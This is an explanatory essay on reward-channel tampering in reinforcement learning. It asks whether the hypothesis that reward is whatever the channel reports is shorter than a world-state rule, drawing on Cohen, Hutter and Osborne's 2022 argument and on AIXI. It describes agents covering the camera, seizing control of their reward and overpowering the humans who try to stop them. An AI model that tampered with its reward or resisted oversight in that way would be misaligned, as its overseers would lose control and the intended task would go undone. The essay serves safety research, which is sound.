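# Is "reward is whatever the channel reports" a simpler hypothesis than a rule about the world?

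## What are the two hypotheses about reward, and what makes one shorter?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called an agent chooses actions and receives observations and a number, called the reward, from its surroundings. Its job is to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Designers arrange for the reward to be high when the agent has done what they want, and they hope that an agent pursuing reward will end up doing the task.

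The reward number reaches the agent through physical equipment, such as a camera, a cable and a memory cell, which together make up the reward channel. An agent that learns from experience what produces its reward can therefore explain the same history in two ways. Reward may equal whatever the channel reports, or it may equal some fact about the world that the channel normally reports.

According to a familiar argument in AI safety, the first explanation, that reward is whatever the channel reports, is simpler because it takes fewer bits to write down, so an agent that favours simple explanations will favour it. Such an agent would stand to gain from tampering, which here means any act that makes the channel's reading differ from the fact it normally reports. The argument applies most cleanly to AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) raise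 a related worry in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. They argue that an advanced agent will meet "a fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal" and will respond by interfering with its own reward. This is separate from the claim that the first explanation is shorter, which they may or may not accept.

### Learning what produces reward

A programmer can program the rules of chess into an agent, so the agent only has to find good moves, not learn what moves do. Michael Cohen, first author of the 2022 paper, says nobody has an equivalent program for the real world (*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea). An agent acting in the real world has to learn the effects of its actions as it goes, including their effects on reward.

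An article in The Conversation that accompanied the paper traces the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson wondered how to assign two untested treatments among patients so that as many as possible would be cured. The action was the choice of treatment, and the reward was a cured patient. Thompson could not know beforehand how his choices would affect cures, but he could observe the results and adjust.

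The agent learns a world model, a program that predicts its observations and rewards from its actions. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) defines a world model as a function that takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, plus the next action, and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. Under this definition, the model need not contain anything a person would recognise as a room or a camera. The two hypotheses about reward are much easier to state for models that do contain such things, and people who discuss them usually assume that an advanced agent's models will.

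A cautious agent keeps many world models at once and gives each a probability, called its weight. After every step it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability that the model assigned to what happened, then rescaling the weights so they sum to one. In Thompson's problem, for example, suppose a doctor starts with two equally weighted models of a new treatment, which cures 80% of patients under model A and 40% under model B. One cured patient moves the weights to 2/3 and 1/3, because the cure was twice as probable under A. A second cure moves them to 4/5 and 1/5.

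Evidence changes the relative weights of two models only when they give it different probabilities, and this causes most of the trouble with reward. If both models had put the cure rate at 80%, the results from a thousand patients would have left their weights unchanged.

### The magic box

Cohen's standard illustration assumes away the problem that usually arises first, which is that people do not know how to measure how good the world is. In the illustration, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that is always correct and shows how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The natural way to get help from an AI system is to show it the number, let it learn how its actions change the number, and have it pick actions that raise the number.

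But the agent is a program in a computer and the box is elsewhere, so the designers point a camera at the box, run character-recognition software on the picture, and pass the result to the agent as its reward. The choice of equipment matters little. Cohen says the designers could instead send economic data from a financial terminal over the internet, since some physical system would still have to carry the number.

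The *signal hypothesis* is that reward equals the reading at some point in the reward channel, here the number the camera sees. A *world-state hypothesis* is that reward equals a fact about the world that the channel normally reports, here the number on the box, whatever the camera sees. Many world-state hypotheses are possible, since reward might instead track another statistic that has so far risen and fallen with the number on the box. The *intended rule* is the world-state hypothesis the designers want the agent to learn, here that reward equals the number on the box.

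This example uses invented figures to compare the two hypotheses. For three days the camera has a clear view of the box. On the fourth day someone, possibly the agent, puts a sheet of paper marked "1.00" in front of the box.

| Day | Box displays | Camera sees | Reward predicted by the signal hypothesis | Reward predicted by the world-state hypothesis | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
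| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 (paper) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The first three days favour neither hypothesis, and more days like them wouldn't change that. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen calls the two equally correct for an agent that never interrupts the channel. Their predictions first differ on the fourth day, when the camera picks up the number on the paper and the software passes it on. The agent receives a reward of 1.00 while the box still displays 0.58, which contradicts the world-state hypothesis, so the agent drops it.

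The experiment could not have come out the other way, because reward reaches the agent through the camera. A change at the camera changes the reward even when the box stays the same, and a change at the box has no effect on the reward unless it reaches the camera. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2022 paper that an agent may suppose its designers were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

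Each point along the channel gives a different signal hypothesis. Reward might equal the number the camera sees, the output of the character-recognition program, the voltage pattern on a wire, or the contents of a memory cell. The sheet of paper does not distinguish these hypotheses, because the false number passes through every point. To tell the camera hypothesis from the wire hypothesis, the agent would have to interfere with the channel somewhere between the two.

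Which hypothesis the agent acts on matters a great deal to the designers. If the agent is sure that reward follows the number on the box, it gains nothing by putting a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It can gain only by raising the number on the box, which by assumption means making the world better. If it is sure that reward follows what the camera sees, its best plan is to put the paper in front of the lens and make sure nobody ever removes it.

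### Where "proximal" and "distal" come from

Cohen calls the signal hypothesis the proximal model and the world-state hypothesis the distal model, because the camera is closer to the agent's computation than the box is. The terms come from the problem of distal content in the philosophy of mind. Garson illustrates this problem in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* by asking what makes a mental representation represent a snake rather than the snake-shaped impression on the retina, which comes between the snake and the brain.

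In the stock example, certain cells in a toad's midbrain become active when a worm is present. Light from the worm forms an image on the toad's retina, and a signal then travels along the optic nerve to those cells. A theory on which a state means whatever reliably causes it has trouble supporting the intuitive reading, that the activity means "there's a worm", because every link in this chain correlates with the activity about as well as the worm does. Fred Dretske, whose solution Garson prefers, considered animals that can detect the same thing in more than one way. If the sight and the sound of a rattlesnake both trigger the same inner state, that state is no more about the sight than about the sound, so the snake itself is the only non-arbitrary candidate left.

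The parallel with reward is close but incomplete. Philosophers want to know what the toad's state means, and no experiment on toads settles that directly. A reward-maximising agent needs only a rule that predicts its next reward, and the sheet of paper is a good test of such a rule. Until someone runs that test, though, the agent is in much the same position as the philosophers. Several links in one causal chain fit everything it has seen, so it needs another reason to prefer one of them.

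### Counting bits

Simplicity is the usual candidate for that other ground. In everyday use the word is vague, but algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics, replaces it with a count. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard definition. Fix a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program; for most purposes one can think of a fixed programming language instead. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program p that makes U print x:

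K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no much shorter program can reproduce it. The same measure applies to a hypothesis once it is written as a program that makes predictions. Its *description length* is the number of bits in the shortest program that states it, which depends somewhat on the programming language.

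Conditional complexity matters at least as much here. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine already has y as an input. A long novel takes millions of bits to specify from scratch, but hardly any if the machine already has a copy. Similarly, an agent that has learned to get around in the world doesn't start from scratch with boxes and cameras. If its world model already describes both, both hypotheses can use that description and neither has to repeat it. Each hypothesis still has to specify where in the modelled world the reward is found, and that part is called its *pointer*.

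The *gap* is the total description length of the world-state hypothesis minus that of the signal hypothesis. A positive gap means the signal hypothesis is shorter.

The intuition that the signal hypothesis is shorter is strongest when it refers to the very end of the channel and the world-state hypothesis is as grand as "how good the world is". The reading is already a number at a definite place close to the agent, so the signal hypothesis need only copy it. A fact about the world may be far away, spread over many objects, and hard to compute even after the program has found it. The intuition is much weaker for the camera and the box. Both are ordinary objects in the same room, both involve a number between 0 and 1, and a program has to locate either one before it can read anything from it, so the definitions alone do not make the camera shorter to specify than the box.

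### From bits to probabilities

The *simplicity prior* connects a hypothesis's description length to an agent's beliefs. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit, so a program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. This is also the chance of producing that particular program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive the same weights from indifference, using the example of a box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. In one code, the first digit separates vegetables from fruit and a second digit separates the fruits, so the carrot is 0, the apple is 10 and the orange is 11. Somebody who is indifferent at every digit gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. Because no codeword is the beginning of another, weights of this kind never add up to more than one. Under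 a code with a single letter for each item, all three would get 1/3, so the prior depends on the choice of language.

Suppose the signal hypothesis takes 50 bits to state and the world-state hypothesis takes 60. These figures are arbitrary, and only the difference matters. The prior odds are 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2⁻⁶⁰, which is 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1 in favor of the signal hypothesis. If these were the only two candidates, the agent would start out about 99.9% confident in the signal hypothesis. Yet ten bits is a small difference in program length, roughly the information needed to pick one item from a list of a thousand.

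Experience then multiplies these odds by a factor:

odds after the data = 2^gap × (probability of the data under the signal hypothesis ÷ probability of the data under the world-state hypothesis)

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two hypotheses give every past reward the same probability, so the fraction equals one and the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 however long the agent watches. The small difference in length continues to determine which hypothesis the agent favors, though ordinary evidence would outweigh it within minutes if the hypotheses made different predictions. Once the agent has tried the sheet of paper, the odds depend almost entirely on the fraction, and the difference in length hardly matters, whichever hypothesis is shorter. The claim about length therefore matters mainly before the agent first tampers, when it has to guess what tampering would bring.

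### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter described in a 2000 paper, takes this reasoning to its limit. The agent considers every program that could serve as its environment, taking in actions and outputting what the agent perceives. It keeps the programs that reproduce the history so far and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length. For each available action, it calculates the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifespan, averaged over these weighted programs and assuming it will also choose its later actions to maximise reward. It then takes the action with the highest total. Nobody can build such an agent, because the sum over programs is uncomputable, and people who use AIXI in arguments treat it as an ideal that real systems might approach.

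In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) splits AIXI's input in each cycle into an ordinary observation and a numerical reward, and the environment writes both onto the tape that AIXI reads. The formula contains no box, camera or designers, although Hutter explains that humans will eventually play the part of the environment and will want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. For AIXI, both hypotheses about reward are claims about how the environment produces the number it writes on the tape. In one set of programs the number comes from a simulated camera, and in another it comes from a simulated box. AIXI averages over both sets, so it doesn't have to choose between them.

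Hutter also proves that AIXI's predictions converge on the truth in any computable environment, but only for the course of events that actually happens. The proof does not cover actions the agent never took. An AIXI that has left the camera alone may therefore predict its rewards almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about what would happen if it covered the box with the sheet of paper.

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that one of AIXI's world models makes reward depend on "which key is pressed on a certain computer". They expected this model to dominate the agent's beliefs because it is true, rather than because it is short. Their reason would hold even if the model were the longer of the two, provided that the agent at some point had experience that distinguished them. The familiar argument, which follows, relies on length instead and needs no such experience.

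1. The agent predicts its rewards with learned world models, and its starting probabilities for them follow a simplicity prior.
2. The signal hypothesis and the world-state hypothesis fit every past reward equally well.
3. The signal hypothesis has the shorter description, so the gap is positive.
4. From 1, 2 and 3: the agent gives the signal hypothesis more weight than the world-state hypothesis, by a factor of two for each bit of the gap.
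5. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over its hypotheses by weight.
6. Some act of tampering within the agent's power would bring more reward under the signal hypothesis than leaving the channel alone. At the weights in step 4, this gain outweighs whatever the act would cost under the world-state hypothesis.
7. Conclusion, from 4, 5 and 6: the agent tampers with its reward channel.

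## Did the 2022 paper say that the signal hypothesis is shorter?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne apparently did not say that the signal hypothesis is shorter. Their argument needs the agent to take that hypothesis seriously, which is much weaker than requiring it to have the shorter description. They do not mention description length in their abstract. Their argument rests on six numbered assumptions. Cohen later restated all six in an essay and in the Hear This Idea interview, and the wording here follows those restatements, not the paper.

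### The six assumptions

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does. This includes hypotheses about where its reward comes from, although Cohen later regretted that his wording did not make this obvious. His main example is an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few plays of each game to guess what earns reward and test those guesses, so that it can spend the remaining plays collecting reward.

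Assumption 2 is that the agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, which includes weighing what it would give up to find something out against the value of knowing it. Sometimes a rational agent shouldn't run a test, and Cohen's example is an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. An agent should run the test if the two hypotheses are comparably plausible, testing requires little sacrifice, and it has a long future ahead of it. Cohen does not think this assumption always holds, since he has designed a deliberately pessimistic theoretical agent that violates it.

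Assumption 3 is that the agent has no large bias against the signal hypothesis. Assumption 4 is that the agent can run an experiment that separates the two hypotheses, and that it gives up little reward by doing so, whichever hypothesis is true. Assumption 5 is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably find some way to seize control of its reward. Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat the humans who try to stop it.

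In the familiar argument, the agent puts a sheet of paper in front of the camera because it already thinks the signal hypothesis is probably true and expects the sheet to increase its reward. In Cohen's version, the agent may do so as an experiment, while still thinking that the number on the box is probably what counts. The result then rules out the world-state hypothesis, and the agent tampers in earnest. Cohen accepts that the world-state hypothesis could start out quite a bit more plausible than the signal hypothesis without changing this outcome, as long as the test sacrifices little reward and the agent plans far ahead.

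### What Assumption 3 requires

In the interview, Cohen first describes the two hypotheses as "comparably plausible", then makes the weaker claim that, before it has any evidence, the agent will at least not consider the world-state hypothesis far more plausible. He explains in his essay that Assumption 3 only denies a bias against the signal hypothesis so large that the agent would discard it in advance, and does not posit a bias in its favour. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the summary for general readers in The Conversation, similarly says that an agent without "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world should find both possibilities plausible.

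For an agent with a simplicity prior, this amounts to a floor under the gap:

gap > −T

T is how many bits longer than the world-state hypothesis the signal hypothesis must be before the agent disregards it. Cohen gives no value for T, but his billion-to-one example corresponds to about 30 bits, so this example uses T = 30. Assumption 3 then holds if the world-state hypothesis is 10 bits shorter, and also if the signal hypothesis is 500 bits shorter. The familiar argument, by contrast, requires the signal hypothesis to be shorter.

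Cohen mainly argues that very capable agents are unlikely to rule out the signal hypothesis in advance, because doing so would be dogmatic. Dogmatism more or less means dismissing, without evidence, hypotheses that a person would find reasonable, and history suggests that it makes people worse at most things they attempt. An agent that ruled out the signal hypothesis in this way would probably rule out many other reasonable hypotheses too, and would be less capable as a result.

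I find this persuasive against an agent that is narrow-minded in general, but a simplicity prior isn't narrow-minded in that way.

Such a prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight but gives less to longer ones, even those that people find reasonable. If the signal hypothesis took 200 more bits to state than the world-state hypothesis, an otherwise open-minded agent would start out almost certain that the signal hypothesis was false. The argument from dogmatism therefore needs the further premise that hypotheses people find reasonable are fairly short in the agent's own language.

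Cohen offers some support for that premise. He expects developers to build many advanced agents on top of pre-trained world models, much as they reuse pre-trained models today. In the interview he adds that once an agent has to understand computers, cameras and infrastructure for its work, representing the signal hypothesis no longer adds much complexity. The same should be true of the world-state hypothesis, though, since a model detailed enough to contain the camera presumably contains the box. Cohen's point supports Assumption 3, which requires only that the signal hypothesis not be too complex, but it is not a reason to think that the signal hypothesis is the simpler of the two.

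Another exchange in the interview suggests that Cohen thinks designers can change the difference in length between the two hypotheses. One of the hosts asked whether they could hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some signal for this, such as a button, and that the signal hypothesis could then become "reward equals what the camera sees, except when somebody is pressing the button". This makes the signal hypothesis a little longer and leaves the world-state hypothesis unchanged. He thought designers might try to make the signal hypothesis so long in this way that the agent never considers it, and he wanted other people to investigate whether that is reasonable. He also expects Assumption 3 to fail for an agent that only plays chess, because he considers the world-state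 hypothesis much simpler in that case, so he can't believe that the signal hypothesis is always shorter.

### How confident is Cohen in Assumption 3?

In the essay, Cohen estimated what share of agents would violate each of his assumptions in a future where at least ten groups run extremely advanced agents without trying to avoid those assumptions. He gave a 25% chance that Assumption 3 fails for at least 35% of the agents, a 10% chance that it fails for at least 75%, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%.

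Cohen deliberately made these figures optimistic. He was estimating the chance that humanity survives advanced AI, and he thought it might survive if one of the assumptions failed. He chose figures that he was willing to defend against somebody more hopeful than himself, and he warned readers not to assume that his real credences were close to them. His real probability that Assumption 3 fails should therefore be lower. Even taken at face value, the figures imply at least a 75% chance that the assumption holds for more than 65% of the agents.

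He gives similar figures for Assumption 4: a 30% chance that it fails for at least 30% of agents, 10% for at least 70%, and 3% for at least 90%. He gives only a 10% chance that Assumption 1 fails for even 5% of agents. He cautions against ranking his real credences by his optimistic ones, though the figures might suggest that he considers Assumption 3 one of the less certain assumptions.

All of this is one researcher's judgement about large biases against the signal hypothesis. Assumption 3 would very likely hold for an agent for which the world-state hypothesis is five bits shorter, and so 32 times as probable at the start. So we can't infer from the credences how often the signal hypothesis is shorter.

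### AIXI and the key on a certain computer

The 2021 argument about AIXI, in which reward depends on which key somebody presses, doesn't rely on length either. Cohen and colleagues assume that a probabilistic Turing machine, an idealised computer that can also use random numbers, could simulate the world. That assumption guarantees that AIXI's models include the key-press model, and because that model is true, it "will likely come to dominate" AIXI's beliefs. If some policy would then let AIXI take over the world and maximise its reward, AIXI would find that policy and carry it out.

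The key-press model's exact length doesn't matter as long as it is finite, because enough evidence can make up for any finite handicap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the key-press model is 40 bits longer than a rival on which reward follows the operator's actual opinion. The odds against it start at about a trillion to one. The operator then announces a score of 3 but hits the 8 by mistake, in full view of the agent, and a reward of 8 arrives. If the key-press model was nearly certain of that reward and the rival gave it about one chance in a thousand, the slip provides about ten bits of evidence for the key-press model. Four such slips bring the odds level, and a fifth puts the key-press model ahead by about a thousand to one.

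If the operator never makes a mistake and the agent never interferes with the keyboard, the odds may stay at a trillion to one. The word "likely" in the paper's sentence has to allow for that possibility.

The same paper also gives formal results about BoMAI, an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximise only its reward in the current episode. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI learns to earn reward at least as well as a human mentor. The proof requires a prior (a set of starting probabilities) that has finite entropy, or roughly, finite initial uncertainty, and gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true way of acting. The prior does not have to favour short programs. Only the safety result needs a particular kind of prior, one that limits memory.

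### Three different claims

People can mean at least three things when they say that an agent will come to believe the signal hypothesis, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The *strong claim* is that the signal hypothesis has a shorter description than every world-state hypothesis that fits the agent's history. The claim has to cover every such hypothesis because if even one is much shorter than the signal hypothesis, it gets most of the weight, and an agent that trusts it may see nothing to gain from tampering. The third premise of the familiar argument, that the gap is positive, is an instance of the strong claim. If Cohen is right about chess, the strong claim is false in general, though it could still be true of agents in richer environments.

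The *moderate claim* is that the two descriptions are of comparable length and either could be the shorter one. Assumption 3 is close to this but requires only that the world-state hypothesis not be much shorter than the signal hypothesis. If either hypothesis were shorter by hundreds of bits, the moderate claim would be false. Assumption 3 would probably be false too if the world-state hypothesis were the shorter one, but a much shorter signal hypothesis would not weaken Cohen's argument.

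The *evidential claim* is that the agent eventually favors the signal hypothesis because it is true. This can hold whichever hypothesis is shorter, provided that the agent has enough experience of cases where their predictions differ. The argument about AIXI is a clear example. The 2022 argument also uses the evidential claim, and relies on Assumption 3 to ensure that the agent still considers the signal hypothesis until it runs its test.

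"True" needs care here, because the reward channel has many points along it. Reward follows the key only while the keyboard is plugged in. An agent that unplugged the keyboard and fed its own voltages into the wire would learn that the key-press hypothesis was also false, and would move on to one about the wire. The evidence favours the furthest point along the channel among those the agent has managed to separate, and that point need not have the shortest description.

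### Has anyone made the strong claim?

A partial search, which did not cover papers from 2025 and 2026, found no author who asserts the strong claim. Earlier writers may have seen no need for it. Cohen complains that earlier writers on AI risk missed the fact that both hypotheses are viable, and assumed that a reward-maximising agent would consider only the signal hypothesis. Writers who made that assumption would have had no reason to measure the world-state hypothesis.

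The closest result concerns a different problem, working out what a person wants from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats behaviour as the product of a reward function, which states what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. Many different pairs produce the same behaviour. For instance, a planner that maximises a reward function acts just like a planner that minimises the negative of that function. The paper proves that this reversed pair is comparable in complexity to the original, so preferring short descriptions does not distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

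The paper also argues that some degenerate pairs are close to the minimum possible complexity, while any pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex. As in the strong claim, an unwanted explanation is shorter than the intended one. But the argument about reasonable pairs is mostly qualitative, and it doesn't apply directly to reward channels. One can explain any behaviour without describing anybody's values, by using a planner that ignores the reward function and simply outputs that behaviour. The signal hypothesis has no equally simple shortcut, at least when it refers to a camera or a key, because it still has to specify where in the world the reading is.

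*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI safety, is closer in subject. In its example, designers want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of the AI's webcam, and another presses a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry. One day the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button while the webcam shows a scarf. A theory about what gets the button pressed can explain that label, but no theory about strawberries can. A theory about the button can also use everything that is useful about strawberries, because real strawberries do cause people to press it. The best predictor of the labels is therefore "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed".

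This is the evidential claim. The article even calls the causal model that includes the labeller's psychology "more complicated". One of its suggested remedies is to cap the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it, which could help only if the unwanted concept is longer. But in discussing another remedy, the article warns that the "'real' simplest relation" between objects and labels might re-emerge after training has suppressed it.

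The two descriptions are compatible, because "simplest" can apply to a hypothesis alone or to a hypothesis together with the data it has to explain. Suppose again that the world-state hypothesis is 40 bits shorter, and that each slip adds ten bits because it has to be recorded as an exception. After five slips, the world-state hypothesis plus its exceptions is ten bits longer than the signal hypothesis, which needs no exceptions. A writer could then fairly call the signal hypothesis the simplest explanation of the record, even though it is still 40 bits longer as a hypothesis. In a record without slips or tampering, there are no exceptions to count, so the comparison depends only on the lengths of the hypotheses.

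## How many bits does each hypothesis cost?

The strong claim is about program lengths, so the obvious test is to write both hypotheses as programs and count their bits. The count below is a reconstruction, not taken from the 2022 paper. It applies standard definitions, mostly Hutter's, to the camera and the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne might have set it up differently.

### "Reward is the number I receive"

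The signal hypothesis is appealing partly because it sounds like "reward is the number I receive", which is true of every reinforcement learning agent by definition. In Hutter's account of AIXI, the reward is the first part of the input xₖ that the agent reads in cycle k. This holds in every possible environment, so the statement rules nothing out and isn't a hypothesis about the world. Stating it adds no bits because it is already in the definition of the agent.

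The hypothesis "reward is whatever the channel reports" also predicts nothing, and AIXI's hypotheses have to predict. Hutter describes the agent and its environment as two machines that share a pair of tapes. In each cycle the agent writes its action, the environment program reads the action and writes xₖ, which includes the reward, and then the agent reads xₖ. A candidate environment program therefore has to produce the reward before the agent receives it. It can't copy the reward from the agent, because each machine does its work on a private tape that the other can't read. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) imposes the same order on BoMAI's world models.

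One can turn the definitional sentence into a program, but the program predicts poorly. It contains no information about where the number comes from, so it has to give every possible reward the same probability. If rewards run from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, that is 1/101 for each value. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, accounts for this by adding |log₂ P| to the length of a theory, where P is the probability that the theory gave to what actually happened. Each reward then adds log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, to the uniform program's total. Suppose a second program uses 40 bits to locate the camera, predicts every reward exactly, and is otherwise the same. The two totals are about equal after six daily rewards, and after 100 the uniform program's total is more than 600 bits larger.

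Hutter gives a more extreme example of a theory that is short because it leaves out information needed for prediction. A tiny program can print the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) in a single endless string. Every finite record appears somewhere in that string, including a complete record of our universe. But to predict anything from the string, you have to know where in it to look, and that address is as long as the record itself.

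The hypothesis that motivates tampering is about a physical reading at a certain place in the world. A program for it has to simulate the channel well enough to work out how a sheet of paper would change the reading, then copy the reading from that place onto the tape. Without the simulation, the program would not predict that the paper raises reward, and the agent would have no reason to look for paper. Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The message here has to be physical too, because a sheet of paper cannot change a definition.

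### What the two programs share

Let W be the part of a world model that simulates the agent's surroundings. It takes in the agent's actions and works out what happens to the box, the camera, the room and the people in it. W by itself outputs no rewards. To get them, one adds a reward rule, a further program that reads something off the simulation and writes it on the tape. Let c be the pointer to the channel, which reads the number the camera sees, and let f be the rule that reads the fact about the world. The lengths are then:

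signal hypothesis: K(W) + K(c|W)

world-state hypothesis: K(W) + K(f|W)

gap = K(f|W) − K(c|W)

K(c|W) is the conditional complexity of c, given W. Both totals contain K(W), so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other.

A program might save bits by mixing the world and the rule together, for instance by reusing part of W's text as an address. The conditional measure already allows for this, because the program for c may read W and reuse anything in it. By a standard theorem in algorithmic information theory, the sum equals the length of the shortest combined program, up to a constant that depends only on the programming language, as long as W is given in its shortest form. Because of this constant, a gap of one or two bits means little.

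Hutter proposed a similar count for theories of physics. He argues that a theory of the whole universe cannot predict anyone's experience unless it also specifies where the observer is. He therefore defines a complete theory as a program q that generates the universe and a program s that extracts from it what one observer sees. He models the observer as a video camera, and s specifies the camera's location, orientation and abilities. Among the theories that reproduce all past observations, he selects the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s).

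Hutter also uses the sum to compare theories with different worlds. The heliocentric model of the planets has a simpler q than the geocentric model, but its s must include a change of coordinates because astronomers look at the sky from Earth. If both models predicted perfectly, the heliocentric one would have the smaller sum only if it saved more bits in q than it added in s. Hypotheses about reward must also be compared by their sums when they come with different worlds. Here both use the same W, so only the rules matter.

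W may be very long. Hutter guesses, as a quick rule of thumb, that a naive program simulating known physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest one might be a tenth of that. At 20,000 bytes, W is 160,000 bits long. If c then adds 40 bits and f adds 42, the two hypotheses start with weights of 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁴⁰ and 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁴². Both weights are tiny, but the first is four times the second, and it still would be if W were a tenth as long.

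The same goes for anything else that affects both hypotheses equally. Hutter points out that when neither theory predicts certain observations, we can leave the bits needed to record them out of the comparison. The rescaling in Bayes' rule multiplies every model's weight by the same factor, so it doesn't change the odds between any two models.

### Pointing at the sensors

A world model has to predict observations as well as rewards. Under either hypothesis, then, the program needs a pointer to the agent's sensors, the places in the simulated world where its observations arise. Hutter's letter s will do for this pointer. Both programs contain s, so its length cancels just as W's does, but having s available can make c cheaper:

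gap = K(f|W,s) − K(c|W,s)

If the agent also receives the camera's picture as an observation, s already leads to the camera, and c can be as short as "the number in that picture". AIXI receives reward and observation side by side in a single string. In BoMAI's sealed room, the operator enters a line of text as the observation and a number between 0 and 1 as the reward, presumably at the same keyboard. A program that can find the text needs few extra bits to find the number. If an agent's input is a block of 1,024 numbers and one of them is the reward, ten bits are enough to pick it out of the block.

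Starting from nothing would take many more bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so an index number for the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking out Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and one person from seven billion takes another 33, which makes 111 bits in all. This total covers only the index numbers. The program also needs code to recognise stars, planets and people in the simulation and put them in order, and the code to recognise a person in a description of particles may take far more than 33 bits.

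Hutter mentions coordinates as an alternative that would take somewhat more bits, but gives no figure. The observable universe has a volume of roughly 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, so specifying one cubic centimetre of it takes about 288 bits, and specifying one second in 14 billion years takes another 59. The total is about 350 bits, not counting those the program needs to follow the camera as the Earth carries it around the Sun at 30 kilometres a second.

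None of this favours the camera over the box, because nearly all of the address is the address of the room. Inside a room of 50 cubic metres, about 26 bits will pick out one cubic centimetre, whether it contains part of a lens or part of a display. The discount from s does favour the camera, since s leads to the camera and not to the box. How large that advantage can be depends on how hard it is to get from one to the other. (If the reward travels on a separate wire that supplies no observations, s is less help, and c may need an address of its own.)

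### One causal step back

A "world-state" rule has to mean a rule whose reward differs from the camera's reading under at least one act of tampering. If the term covered rules about any fact about the world, c would be a world-state rule too, because the number the camera records is a fact about the world. The strong claim would then be false, since it would require c to be shorter than itself.

Even so, c cannot be much shorter than all such rules. Let c read the memory cell that holds the reward, and consider the rule "the quantity one causal step before this reading". One step back from the memory cell is the output of the character-recognition program. The two agree for as long as the output reaches the cell unaltered, and they come apart if someone overwrites the cell, so the new rule is a world-state rule in the narrower sense. Its program can be the program for c with one added instruction,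 to step back. This gives a bound:

K(one step before c | W) ≤ K(c|W) + b

Here b is the number of bits in the added instruction, including those needed to choose between causes when a reading has several. For example, a camera's picture depends on the display, the lighting and the lens, and two bits are enough to pick one of the three. If W records what causes what, b should be a handful of bits. Going back several steps instead of one adds little to b, since "repeat this five times" is hardly longer than "do this once", although each step with several causes may add a bit or two.

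The smallest gap is therefore at most b. If b is 5, some world-state hypothesis always starts out no worse than 32 to 1 against the signal hypothesis. The strong claim might still be true, but only by a few bits rather than hundreds. Likewise, in the other direction, "one causal step after the display" is a rule that reads the camera, so c is at most slightly longer than the rule for the display. Neighbours in a causal chain have nearly the same description length, and telling which is shorter takes detailed knowledge of W.

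The size of b depends on what kind of model W is. A simulation of particles contains no list of causes, so the program would also need a method for tracing a reading back to whatever produced it, which might add hundreds of bits to b. Some learned models compute probabilities directly from a history, without representing objects. A program can't refer to the camera or the box in such a model, so the bits can't be counted.

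The bound offers designers little reassurance, because an agent that believes reward equals the output of the character-recognition program has no reason to overwrite the memory cell but still has reason to put the sheet of paper in front of the camera. Only a rule that ties reward to the box removes that incentive. In a realistic version, with a thermometer in place of the magic box, the rule would have to tie reward to the temperature itself, because otherwise the agent could gain by holding a match to the thermometer.

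The channel hypothesis can be much simpler than a world-state rule only if that rule is complicated in its own right and can't be described briefly in terms of the channel's reading. People who expect a large gap are usually thinking of the rule the designers intended.

### The count with figures

The intended rule in the original example is simple because the difficult evaluation is left to the magic box. Real designers have no such box, so they might instead have a human operator judge the agent's work and write a score on a card, which the camera then reads. The intended rule might then be that reward equals the operator's satisfaction.

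The table uses invented figures for both versions of the example. The signal hypothesis takes 40 bits on top of W in every row. The last column treats the two hypotheses in each row as the only candidates.

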